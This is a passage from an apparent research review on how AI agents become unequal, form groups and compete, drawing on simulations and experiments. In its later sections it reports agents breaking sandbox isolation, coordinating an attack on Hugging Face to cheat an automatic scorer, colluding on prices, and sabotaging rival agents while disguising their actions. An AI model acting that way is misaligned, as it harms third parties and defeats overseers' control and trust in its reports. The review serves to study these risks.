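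The loop therefore needs increasing returns to widen relative gaps. Direct competition is a likely source of such returns. An agent that is 1% better at pricing a contract than its only rival may win the whole contract, not 1% more of it. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) describes a similar effect in an extended yard-sale model, which replaces the fair coin with one that favours the richer agent.

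The nearest simulation is about people who buy AI, not agents that buy computing power. Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2022), in *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, had 500 simulated people play randomly generated games in pairs. People with an AI system saw the true payoffs, while the others saw distorted ones. People tended to copy whoever was doing better, but they could adopt an AI system only if their payoff was above its price. Several kinds of AI were available, and the one that maximised its owner's payoff did best.

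Without AI, the average payoff was 149 and the Gini coefficient was 0.17. When an AI system cost 37, about a quarter of that average, about 54% of the population used selfish AI and had an average payoff of 370. The other 46% averaged −104, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.88. Early adopters gained at the expense of everyone else, who could then no longer afford the AI. When the AI was free, everyone adopted it, and the Gini coefficient spiked briefly before settling at about 0.14.

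In this model, a one-off price was enough to make a temporary lead permanent. The model leaves out the rest of the loop, in which an adopter uses its winnings to buy an even better system.

### A town run by language models

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 language-model agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and moved between 762 businesses. Some owned a business and could set its prices and wages. The simulation recorded every transaction, and two separate programs checked the accounts, so no agent could gain or lose money through an error.

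Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, but a few lasted much longer. Regmi and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. They also measured how closely the agents' final wealth ranking matched their initial one, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Gini coefficient | Share held by richest 10% | Match between first and last ranking |
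|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.672 | 58% | 0.964 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.654 | 54% | 0.832 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.643 | 51% | 0.752 |

The gap narrowed slightly, and agents slowly changed places in the wealth ranking. After two weeks, 21% of them had moved to a different fifth, and after twelve weeks, 45% had. Random reshuffling of wealth would have moved 80%. The 26-week result comes from a single run, in which the Gini coefficient stopped falling after about ten weeks.

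This is weak evidence against cumulative advantage, because wealth had few ways to grow in the town. All the agents in a run used the same model, and none could buy a better one. They also hardly spent anything. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held about 97% of it 311 simulated hours later. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Money accumulated in the businesses. When Regmi and colleagues raised tourist arrivals in their simulated town twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times while total wages stayed almost the same, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners rarely used their power to change prices, although the simulation's design also made prices slow to move. The agents' Gini coefficient was about 0.67 in both the quiet and the busy town, probably because it covered their personal money but not what their businesses held.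 Including business accounts might have shown a widening gap between the owners and the other agents.

Replacing the Qwen model behind all the agents with OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b raised the town's Gini coefficient by about 6% and cut median wealth by 23%. No run mixed the two models, so it remains unknown whether agents with a better model would have become wealthier than their neighbours.

### How influence concentrates among identical agents

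Agents can also become unequal in influence. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave groups of 8 to 512 agents tasks in coding, planning, reasoning and question answering. Every agent in a group had the same model, prompt and tools. The agents made claims, such as a proposed solution or a criticism, which others could revise, contradict, merge or split into subtasks. Venkatesh and Cui recorded more than 1.5 million of these interactions and measured how evenly the agents shared the work.

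The Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions was 0.20 in groups of 8, 0.25 in groups of 32, 0.31 in groups of 128 and 0.39 in groups of 512. The coefficient's maximum possible value is slightly lower in small groups, but this explains only a little of the rise.

Venkatesh and Cui attribute the pattern to preferential attachment, a form of cumulative advantage. A claim that has already attracted responses is more likely to attract the next one. In their model, the chance that an agent picks a claim is proportional to *x*^β, where *x* is the number of earlier responses and β is the strength of the effect. If one claim has 20 responses and another has 10, they are equally likely to get the next response when β is 0. The first is twice as likely when β is 1 and four times as likely when β is 2. Agents whose claims caught on early stayed central to the discussion.

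Across conditions, the estimated β correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the share of work done by the top 10% of active agents. Both numbers come from the same records of who responded to what, so the correlation isn't independent confirmation of the mechanism. The larger inequality also appeared in larger groups, not later in the life of one group. The elite agents had influence over one discussion but owned nothing they could take to the next task. That influence may still matter a great deal if the agents are deciding how to spend money.

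Concentrating the work in the top agents did not make the groups smarter. When activity around a claim was very intense, 68% of runs failed, largely because agents kept adding subtasks and objections without combining them. Venkatesh and Cui tried forcing agents to combine them whenever the backlog grew too large. This reduced the top agents' share of the work and improved task success by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and on which agents could communicate.

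### Herding in 13 populations of language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether early popularity leads to more popularity. It adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs. Only some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song. The songs' popularity was more unequal and less predictable among those participants.

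In the new version, agents built on 13 language models chose among 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Without social influence, agents did not see earlier recommendations. Under weak influence, they saw how many recommendations each song had, and under strong influence, the list also put the most recommended songs first. For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran one population of 1,440 agents without social influence, eight populations of 720 under weak influence and eight of 720 under strong influence. Every population started with no recommendations.

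The mean Gini coefficient was 0.446 without social influence, 0.706 with weak influence and 0.794 with strong influence. Both increases over the baseline were statistically significant, but the difference between weak and strong influence was not.

These figures measure inequality between songs, not between agents. The agents owned nothing and couldn't become richer or poorer. The result bears on inequality between agents only if agents take the place of the songs, for example in a market where buyers' agents choose sellers' agents by their number of past sales. An early lead could then bring a seller more customers, which would extend the lead. This inference is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A neglected seller could also do things a song can't, such as cutting its price.

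The early leaders were not necessarily the best songs. In all 13 models, under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent population did. In Google's small Gemma 3 4B, later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices but only 0.118 with independent appeal.

People in the original experiment partly corrected their early mistakes. In 15 of 16 human populations, later choices were closer to the songs' independent appeal than earlier ones. The language models did not consistently correct theirs. The comparison is loose, because people listened to music while the agents read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models tended to herd less, so herding may weaken in newer models. Each of their populations used a single model, and a mixed population might behave differently.

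### What narrows the gaps

A fall in price is the simplest check on widening gaps. In the simulation by Fernandes and colleagues, higher prices meant fewer adopters and a larger gap between them and everyone else, while free AI removed the gap. An agent that was expensive last year but is cheap this year falls between these cases, because latecomers can now buy it but may already have lost customers or money to those who had it first.

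Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, limit how long an exclusive lead can last. Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that these models were about four months behind closed ones. A principal who can't get the best closed model may therefore have something comparable a few months later, if they can pay for the hardware to run it.

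Four months can still be a long time in a market with strong herding. In the music experiment, 30 agents made up only about 4% of a population, but their choices strongly influenced which songs succeeded. A constant four-month delay can also hide a growing gap in capability. The follower stays the same percentage behind if capabilities improve at a constant percentage rate, but falls further behind if progress speeds up.

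Many cheap agents can also make up for one strong one, though less well when they are alike. To see how quickly the gains shrink, suppose *n* equally accurate agents estimate the value of a house, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Averaging their estimates reduces the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, to this fraction of a single agent's:

*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*

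If agents' errors are independent, averaging the answers of ten agents reduces the variance of the error to 10% of one agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten agents reduce it only to 55% and a hundred to 50.5%, and adding more can't bring it below 50%. Copies of one model with the same instructions probably share many of their errors, and letting them see one another's answers could make their errors more correlated.

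These diminishing returns also limit how much a rich principal gains by buying more agents. Someone who already has a thousand similar agents gains little from another hundred, which might help someone with only one agent a lot. But if the task is to search a thousand sites before anyone else does, each extra agent may be as useful as the last.

### When leaders pull away

The models and experiments suggest that a lead is most likely to grow when the leader can use its earnings to buy an advantage that others can't yet afford, and when a small advantage wins the whole contest. Choosing partners by their past popularity widens the gap further. Catching up is more likely when good models quickly become cheap, extra computing power brings diminishing returns, and buyers judge each offer on its merits. In the town economy, agents could not convert money into ability, and the gap shrank slightly.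 An experiment that let agents spend their earnings on better models would be a much stronger test.

The speed of widening also matters, because a sudden shift in power is one of the standard explanations for why rivals fight.

Even with equal access to AI, members of a larger group may gain more from it. Fernandes and colleagues also modelled two groups whose members cooperate with one another and act against outsiders. Everyone receives the same AI, which reduces the mistakes they make in following this strategy. Avoiding a mistake is worth three times as much when they meet a member of their own group as when they meet an outsider, and members of a larger group meet their own members more often. If one group makes up three-quarters of the population, each of its members gains about 1.7 times as much from the AI as a member of the smaller group.

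## How do AI agents come to act as groups?

In the last model, by Fernandes and colleagues, the two groups existed before anyone received any AI. AI agents often enter a market separately, each working for its own principal, so it isn't obvious which of them would end up on the same side. A group here means agents that act together, or just act alike, towards outsiders. Agents might form a group because they have the same owner or instructions, run on the same model, or have picked up the same habit.

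### Agents with one owner

If Ana runs a hundred agents, they are a group from the start. She can tell them to share what they learn about sellers and never to bid against one another. Each agent only has to follow her instructions, so they need no loyalty to each other. If they clashed with Ben's agents, the conflict would really be between Ana and Ben.

Instructions can also make agents act as a group when they have no common owner. Suppose a company sells the same shopping agent to a million people and tells every copy to prefer certain sellers. Those agents would act together even though their owners have never met and may want opposite things.

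### Copies of the same model

Agents with the same model, software and information often make the same choice without being told to. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents built on one model started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models, but still to behave much more alike than people in the same situation would.

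Agents can behave alike without being allies. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate and badly if both cheat, but each does best by cheating a partner who cooperates. When Anthropic's agents played it repeatedly and could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and cheated at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Sellers can gain from being alike, at their customers' expense. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game, told each to maximise its own profit, and gave them all the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

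Anthropic also counts price matching without communication as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because standard theory predicts that competing sellers with equal costs will also end up at the same price, at or just above cost. How far the price settles above cost would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic did not report this for the runs without communication. If the price was high, the agents were acting as a group towards their customers without an agreement.

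### Programs that recognise their own kind

Agents can also treat their own kind differently from everyone else. Simon DeDeo describes a simple case in the Nautilus article *Is Tribalism a Natural Malfunction?*. He and John Miller, a colleague at Carnegie Mellon University, simulated a population of small programs that played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, many times with each partner. Programs that scored well passed their strategies on to the next generation, with occasional random changes.

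DeDeo and Miller found that one type of program would take over the whole population for hundreds of generations and then suddenly collapse. They had expected the winner to be tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. The programs that took over used their first few moves as a password, for example cooperate, cheat, cheat, cooperate, cheat, cooperate. If the partner made exactly the same moves, both switched to permanent cooperation. After any other response, the program cheated for the rest of the game.

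The usual textbook payoffs show why this works. Suppose both players get 3 points per round if they cooperate and 1 if they cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Over 100 rounds:

| Pairing | Points for each player |
|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat programs | 300 and 300 |
| Two password programs | 294 and 294 |
| Password program against tit-for-tat | 106 and 101 |

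Programs that use the password lose only 6 points to it when they meet each other, but an outsider without it loses about two-thirds of its possible score. With these numbers, the password programs outscore tit-for-tat once they make up just over half the population. Below that share, they meet too few copies of themselves to benefit from the hostility, so they need some luck to get started.

Their dominance ended when copying errors built up in the password. Descendants of the same program stopped recognising one another and fought as fiercely as they had fought outsiders. In the run DeDeo illustrates, widespread cooperation began around generation 300 and collapsed around generation 450.

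These programs had almost no memory or reasoning ability, and DeDeo does not think smarter ones would have to behave the same way. He cites research on programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself. FairBot cooperates with any program that it can prove will cooperate in return, even if that program's code is very different from its own.

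### Prejudice that spreads by copying

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand modelled a different route to favouritism in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (2018). Their simulated agents choose whether to give up something to help another agent, based on its reputation and whether it is an outsider. Agents who share an attitude towards outsiders form a group. Agents also tend to copy the strategies of those who have gained more, so prejudice can spread without any of them working out why it benefits them.

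In a simplified example, an agent loses 1 point by helping another agent, which gains 3. Members of an open group help everyone, while members of a closed group help only each other. Each agent gives and receives help once within its own group, and has one chance to give help to the other group and one chance to receive help from it.

- An open agent earns 2 points within its group and loses 1 by helping an outsider, for a total of 1.
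- A closed agent earns 2 points within its group and receives 3 from an outsider, for a total of 5.

Open agents that copy the higher earners become closed. Once all the agents are closed, each earns 2 points, although each would have earned 4 if all had stayed open.

The example leaves out reputation, which would let open agents stop helping those who never help them. Whitaker, Colombo and Rand found that it was harder for prejudice to take hold when the population contained more groups, because the unprejudiced groups could cooperate with one another. It was also harder when agents learned from outsiders as well as from their own group.

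### Do language models favour their own group?

Language models learn from text written by people, who often favour their own group. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 language models to complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which have not been further trained as assistants, were more positive about "us" and more negative about "them". Only some of the models with further training showed the same pattern.

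Completing a sentence is very different from treating another agent badly. More recent experiments use the minimal-group design that the psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced in 1970. He divided people into groups on a meaningless basis and asked them to share out rewards, and they tended to favour their own group.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) placed 64 agents in two such groups. An agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others, where more for one always meant less for the other. When the two recipients came from different groups, agents favoured their own group in all three versions of the task. The bias disappeared when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether its members were human.

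In that task, the agent making the choice gave up nothing. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 15 OpenAI models and 3 Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between peers. Each agent then divided ten more points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Favouritism is the difference between the two amounts, so a split of 8 and 2 scores 6.

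When the agent could not keep any points, the group's name alone had a median effect of about 6 points on the 12 models most sensitive to it. When the agent could keep points for itself, that effect fell to about 2. The rounds the agents had played together then became more important, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect extended to strangers with the same group name.

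To find out what the agents had learned from those rounds, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. The table gives the resulting favouritism for six of the models.

| Model | Own group had favoured itself | Everyone had split evenly | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
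| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Most agents copied whatever they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism. Chen concludes that the agents were conforming to a norm and had not acquired a lasting group identity.

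This would explain why some of the newest models seemed unbiased at first. In societies with real histories, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Its agents had started with even splits, so that was the only norm they saw. The same model took sides when Chen showed it a history in which everyone else had taken sides.

An individual's past behavior could also outweigh group membership. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous than to a member of their own group who had been stingy. The four smallest models still favored their own group.

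Chen's results depend partly on how the prompt describes the task. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of shared history in GPT-4.1-mini and some other small and mid-sized models. In the nine stronger models, the effect remained under every wording.

Another difficulty is that the models have probably read about the experiments they are taking part in. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people deliberately give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the correct answer. Two Llama models almost never conformed under either prompt.

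Tajfel's experiment is just as well known, so some of the favouritism in the simpler tests may come from models reproducing the expected result. In Bose's version, gpt-oss-120B often refused to divide the points. It may have refused more often in some conditions than in others, which could make the average favouritism in the remaining answers misleading.

### Unequal groups

Chen also gave three groups of four agents different starting wealth, about 105, 55 and 5 points per agent, and all the agents could see these figures. Poorer agents favoured their own group more than richer ones did. With GPT-4.1, favouritism was 5.5 in the poorest group and 1.2 in the richest.

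The agents could then move to another group for free and keep their wealth. On eight of the 15 models, none did. On six others, at most 10% moved, and poor agents were no more likely to join the rich. Most of those who stayed said they did so because members of their group had returned their generosity. When a richer group invited them, many more agents left on some of the weaker models, including 93% of those on GPT-4o.

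Inequality therefore affected how strongly the agents favoured their groups, but it did not create the groups, which Chen had assigned. The poor agents also had no way to take anything from the rich ones. When Chen hid the wealth figures, rich and poor agents no longer differed in how strongly they favoured their groups, and favouritism increased overall.

Hostility from outside did not reliably unite the agents either, although a common threat often strengthens group identity in human conflicts. Chen showed agents five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed theirs. GPT-4o's favouritism towards its own group then rose by 2.4 points, while GPT-5.1's fell by 2.0 points. Chen found no consistent effect across models.

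### Do language models favour other AI systems?

Groups could also form along the line between machines and people. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. They also collected choices from 13 human research assistants, because people should prefer the machine's text too if it is simply better.

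| Item described by GPT-4 | Language models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific paper | 78% | 61% |
| Film | 70% | 58% |

The gap was very large for products, much smaller for papers and films, and absent for films when the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the text. With so few human judges, the comparison can't rule out that the models noticed real strengths most of the judges missed. The models are also old, and current ones may not have the same preferences.

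If each model preferred its own writing, agents might sort themselves into groups by model. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data and found no clear sign of this. After adjusting for how much all five models liked each model's writing and how much each model liked machine-written text in general, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.14). The analysis would almost certainly have detected a preference of 5 points but could have missed one of 3.

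Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the answer matters to its business. Other research he reviews gives mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Several studies found that judges favoured models related to them, as two versions of GPT are, by 3 to 12 points.

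On this evidence, the larger divide is between principals whose offers are written by AI and those whose offers aren't. Laurito and colleagues describe a possible "gate tax", the price people would have to pay for access to a good model to avoid losing business when AI agents do the buying. This divide can arise without anyone intending it and without the agents having any sense of belonging to a group.

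### The agents that joined forces in July 2026

The largest known case of agents forming a group on their own happened while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills. Each agent had its own task and an isolated computer. The agents had no permission to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No rival group of machines opposed them.

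OpenAI investigated, and so did three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written while reasoning. It did not pay for the investigation, but the agreed scope excluded questions such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

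According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the July messages began with an agent that had concluded its task had no legitimate solution, and more than 50 others posted within a few hours. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so most of the agents seeking help were stuck.

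The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most had already obtained the answer by cheating but wrongly believed it would not count. The attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI owned all the agents but meant them to work alone, so shared ownership does not explain this group. A shared model explains more, since one unreleased model produced most of the activity. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, so agents on a different model could join too. OpenAI believes the habit of contacting other agents came from training in which agents work in teams.

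The agents also adopted one another's goals. One agent paused because it doubted that an action was authorised, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles the conformity in Chen's experiments, but here the agents copied behaviour that broke the rules.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 found the messages, Axios reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that these were probably agents already looking for ways to cheat. They may have been unusually easy to persuade, so this case doesn't show that more than half of all agents would join such an effort.

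Some agents that saw the messages refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents that joined did not always work well together. One complained that another agent's programs were blocking its own and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered.

Anderson expects agents with more ambitious goals to be especially likely to seek allies, because they need more resources than they have. He considers the July case mixed evidence for this. The agents looked for help when they were stuck, but the group kept its modest goal of passing a test as it grew.

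Inequality within the group affected who led it. The agent that had started the July exchange passed its work to another with the same task but a larger computing budget, and that agent then directed much of the cheating. Axios describes it as a boss that assigned jobs to the others. Some agents deliberately ended their own attempts at the test to gather information for the rest, accepting a worse result for themselves even though OpenAI had given each of them a separate task.

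## What have agents done when they competed for the same thing?

Agents may compete for charging points, computing time or customers because there may not be enough for all of them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not competing with one another, since one agent's success in the test did not prevent another's. In most experiments where agents did compete, they started as equals, so the results also help to show whether conflict requires inequality.

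### Seven small models sharing one resource

Suppose seven electric cars share a few charging points, and the software in each car repeatedly decides whether to try to connect. If too many try at once, the system overloads. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied a game like this with seven agents built on GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run inside a car or a medical device. Johnson varied the capacity, C, from 1 to 6, where C is the number of agents the resource can serve at once. The capacity-to-population ratio is C divided by the number of agents, N.

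In each round, an agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. Its model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds, as a string of digits, and predicts the next digit. A separate program, which knows C, adds up the probabilities that the model gave to every number from 0 to C. The total, p_LLM, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. Each agent also has a disposition, p, which determines how far it follows this forecast. It tries to use the resource with probability:

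p_eff = p × p_LLM + (1 − p) × (1 − p_LLM)

If the model predicts an 80% chance of room, an agent with p = 1 tries 80% of the time. An agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 20% of the time, while one with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the prediction.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Agents adjust p as they learn | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
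| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Mixed | No | No |
| 4 | Mixed | Yes | No |
| 5 | Mixed | Yes | Yes |

When the resource could serve three agents or fewer, level 1 caused the least overload and level 2 the most. When it could serve four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overload once the ratio of capacity to agents (C/N) rose above about 0.6. The results for all five levels crossed near C/N = 0.5, and they crossed at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

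Johnson explains this by the size of the blocs that act together. When seven agents decide independently, their choices partly cancel out and demand stays close to its average, but when all seven act as one, demand jumps between 0 and 7. The variance of demand, a measure of these swings, grows with the square of each bloc's size. At level 5 the agents usually split into two blocs of three and one agent acting alone, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. A single bloc of seven gives 7² = 49, and seven independent agents give 7.

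The two blocs also tend to do opposite things, because one follows the forecast and the other goes against it. If they always did, three or four agents would try in every round. That would always overload a resource that can serve two but never one that can serve four, which is why the results change so much when capacity is around half the population.

However, the simple level 1 agents had a large advantage. Johnson set each one to try with probability C/N, so that average demand exactly matched capacity. The higher-level agents were given neither number and had to work from past demand, so the comparison partly reflects the fact that only the level 1 agents had the right answer built in.

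Johnson recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points give every car identical, cheap software. This software would match level 1 only if its designer knew how many cars and charging points there would be. Johnson argues that designers can know the ratio in advance. That is plausible for the devices on a hospital ward but less so for a busy road junction.

When the resource was abundant, the agents avoided overload partly by leaving capacity unused. At level 5, average demand stayed at three or four even when the resource could serve five or six.

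### Winning without getting the resource

When the resource could serve only one agent, the level 5 system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, but agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84.2% of the time. Johnson compares this to William Golding's *Lord of the Flies*, a novel in which stranded schoolboys split into violent factions, and argues that some individuals benefit greatly while the group fails.

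If demand stays within capacity, agents that try to use the resource score +1 and those that hold back score −1. If demand exceeds capacity, the scores are reversed, so an agent can win by staying away.

Most of the wins must have come from holding back. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so a typical follower could have won by using the resource in at most 8.5% of rounds. To reach 84.2%, it had to win at least 75.7% of rounds by holding back, about nine-tenths of its wins. Holding back has some value because each failed attempt uses some of a device's power, but a car that avoids a crowded charging point still hasn't charged its battery.

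The groups also came from a rule that Johnson wrote. Each agent builds up loyalty to its group when the group does well, and defects to agents with a more similar disposition when its loyalty falls too low. In a typical run, the GPT-2 agents ended up together, while OPT-125M joined the two Pythia agents instead of OPT-350M, which is from the same model family. This grouping mostly reflects the starting dispositions, which Johnson set high for the GPT-2 agents and low for the other three. He acknowledges that it is unknown whether such agents would form groups without the rule.

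Grouping made scarcity less harmful. With 15 agents and a ratio of 0.40, adding groups cut overload by 11.9 percentage points because it broke up larger herds. But at a ratio of 0.67, it raised overload by 8.9 points. The groups were sets of agents that behaved similarly, and the rules gave no group a way to attack another.

### Are behavioural types tribes?

Mori and Johnson (2026) tried the same kind of game with larger commercial models in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. The game comes from the El Farol Bar problem, which W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. In that problem, people enjoy a bar only if it isn't too crowded, and each has to decide whether to go without knowing what the others will do.

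In 43 runs, three or four agents competed for one or two units of a resource over 30 to 100 rounds. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players. They could not communicate, and nobody told them that the other players were language models.

If four agents competing for two units decided by flipping fair coins, they would overload the system in about 31% of rounds. The smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and the larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities they had given the agents.

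The figure for large models has another problem. An overload in this game requires at least three of the four agents to ask, so if the system overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have asked during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent experiments with large models into a category whose average was 20.6%. If the 72.5% comes from those 20 agents, the two results contradict each other. The claim that more capable models do worse needs better evidence.

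The personality descriptions had a much clearer effect. In one set of runs, three agents on large models competed for a single unit:

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with an overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |
| None (fair coin flips) | 50% |

Mori and Johnson had told the optimists to expect that the bar would not be too crowded, so it is not surprising that they kept going. The optimists did badly by both their own score and the system's. Three agents that each ask in 80% of rounds would overload the system about 90% of the time and average 0.48 winners per round, compared with 0.75 if each agent decided by flipping a fair coin.

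Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents reasoned alike and so asked at the same time. This can cause overload. If every pair among N agents has a correlation of ρ between their choices, the variance of demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they chose independently. But in these runs, Mori and Johnson's measure of diversity implies correlations of only about 0.06 to 0.14. The agents probably caused most of the overload by each asking too often, regardless of what the others did.

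Mori and Johnson then used a statistical method to sort all 154 agents into three types:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which an agent asked | Rounds in which it asked during an overload | Average longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |

The names of the agent types are confusing, because the "opportunistic" agents asked for the resource more often than the "aggressive" ones. Results were unequal across the types. Aggressive agents got the resource fairly regularly, while conservative agents seldom asked and usually found the system overloaded when they did. Three conservative agents got nothing in 100 rounds.

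Mori and Johnson call these types tribes, but each one pools agents from separate runs, and most of those agents never played in the same game. The method returns as many categories as the researcher requests, in this case three. The categories also partly reproduce the agents' instructions, since about 73% of the optimists were classed as opportunistic and 58% of the cautious agents as conservative.

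Members of a tribe treat one another differently from outsiders, as DeDeo and Miller's password programs did. A conservative agent in the bar game could not tell which other agents were conservative, so "behavioural type" would be a better term than "tribe". We can learn little from these results about whether agents form rival groups.

### A flooded job queue

In both of these games, an agent could score by holding back at the right moment, but real queues seldom reward staying out. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 by asking agents to get their jobs through a system with limited bandwidth. Agents with no other way to coordinate soon wrote programs that requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

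Each agent had a reason to send requests more often, because an extra request takes almost no effort and might get its job accepted before another agent's. When every agent does this, the requests clog the system and nobody gains an advantage. This can happen without hostility or a difference in strength, and it is especially likely among copies of one model, which often act alike.

The harm from the flood is hard to judge because Anthropic did not report how many jobs the system could have accepted if the agents had taken turns. 117 might be a small fraction of its capacity or close to all of it. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents agree on rules could help, but only if the agents are inclined to cooperate.

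### Three copies with incompatible orders

The agents in the queue got in one another's way without meaning to. Anthropic ran another experiment, based on behaviour it had seen in real use, in which agents deliberately sabotaged their rivals.

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of the same Claude model each had their own computer and access to a shared server. The server ran a Python program, and each agent had orders to rewrite it in a different language, but only one version could be in use at a time. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

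Every model tested committed sabotage. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, blocked one another's access and disguised what they were doing, using more aggressive measures as the dispute went on. One Mythos Preview agent recognised that locking the others out could harm real colleagues, but weighed that risk against leaving the server unusable.

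Some disputes ended with one agent locking the others out, or with all but one giving up. In other runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders, apologised, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended.

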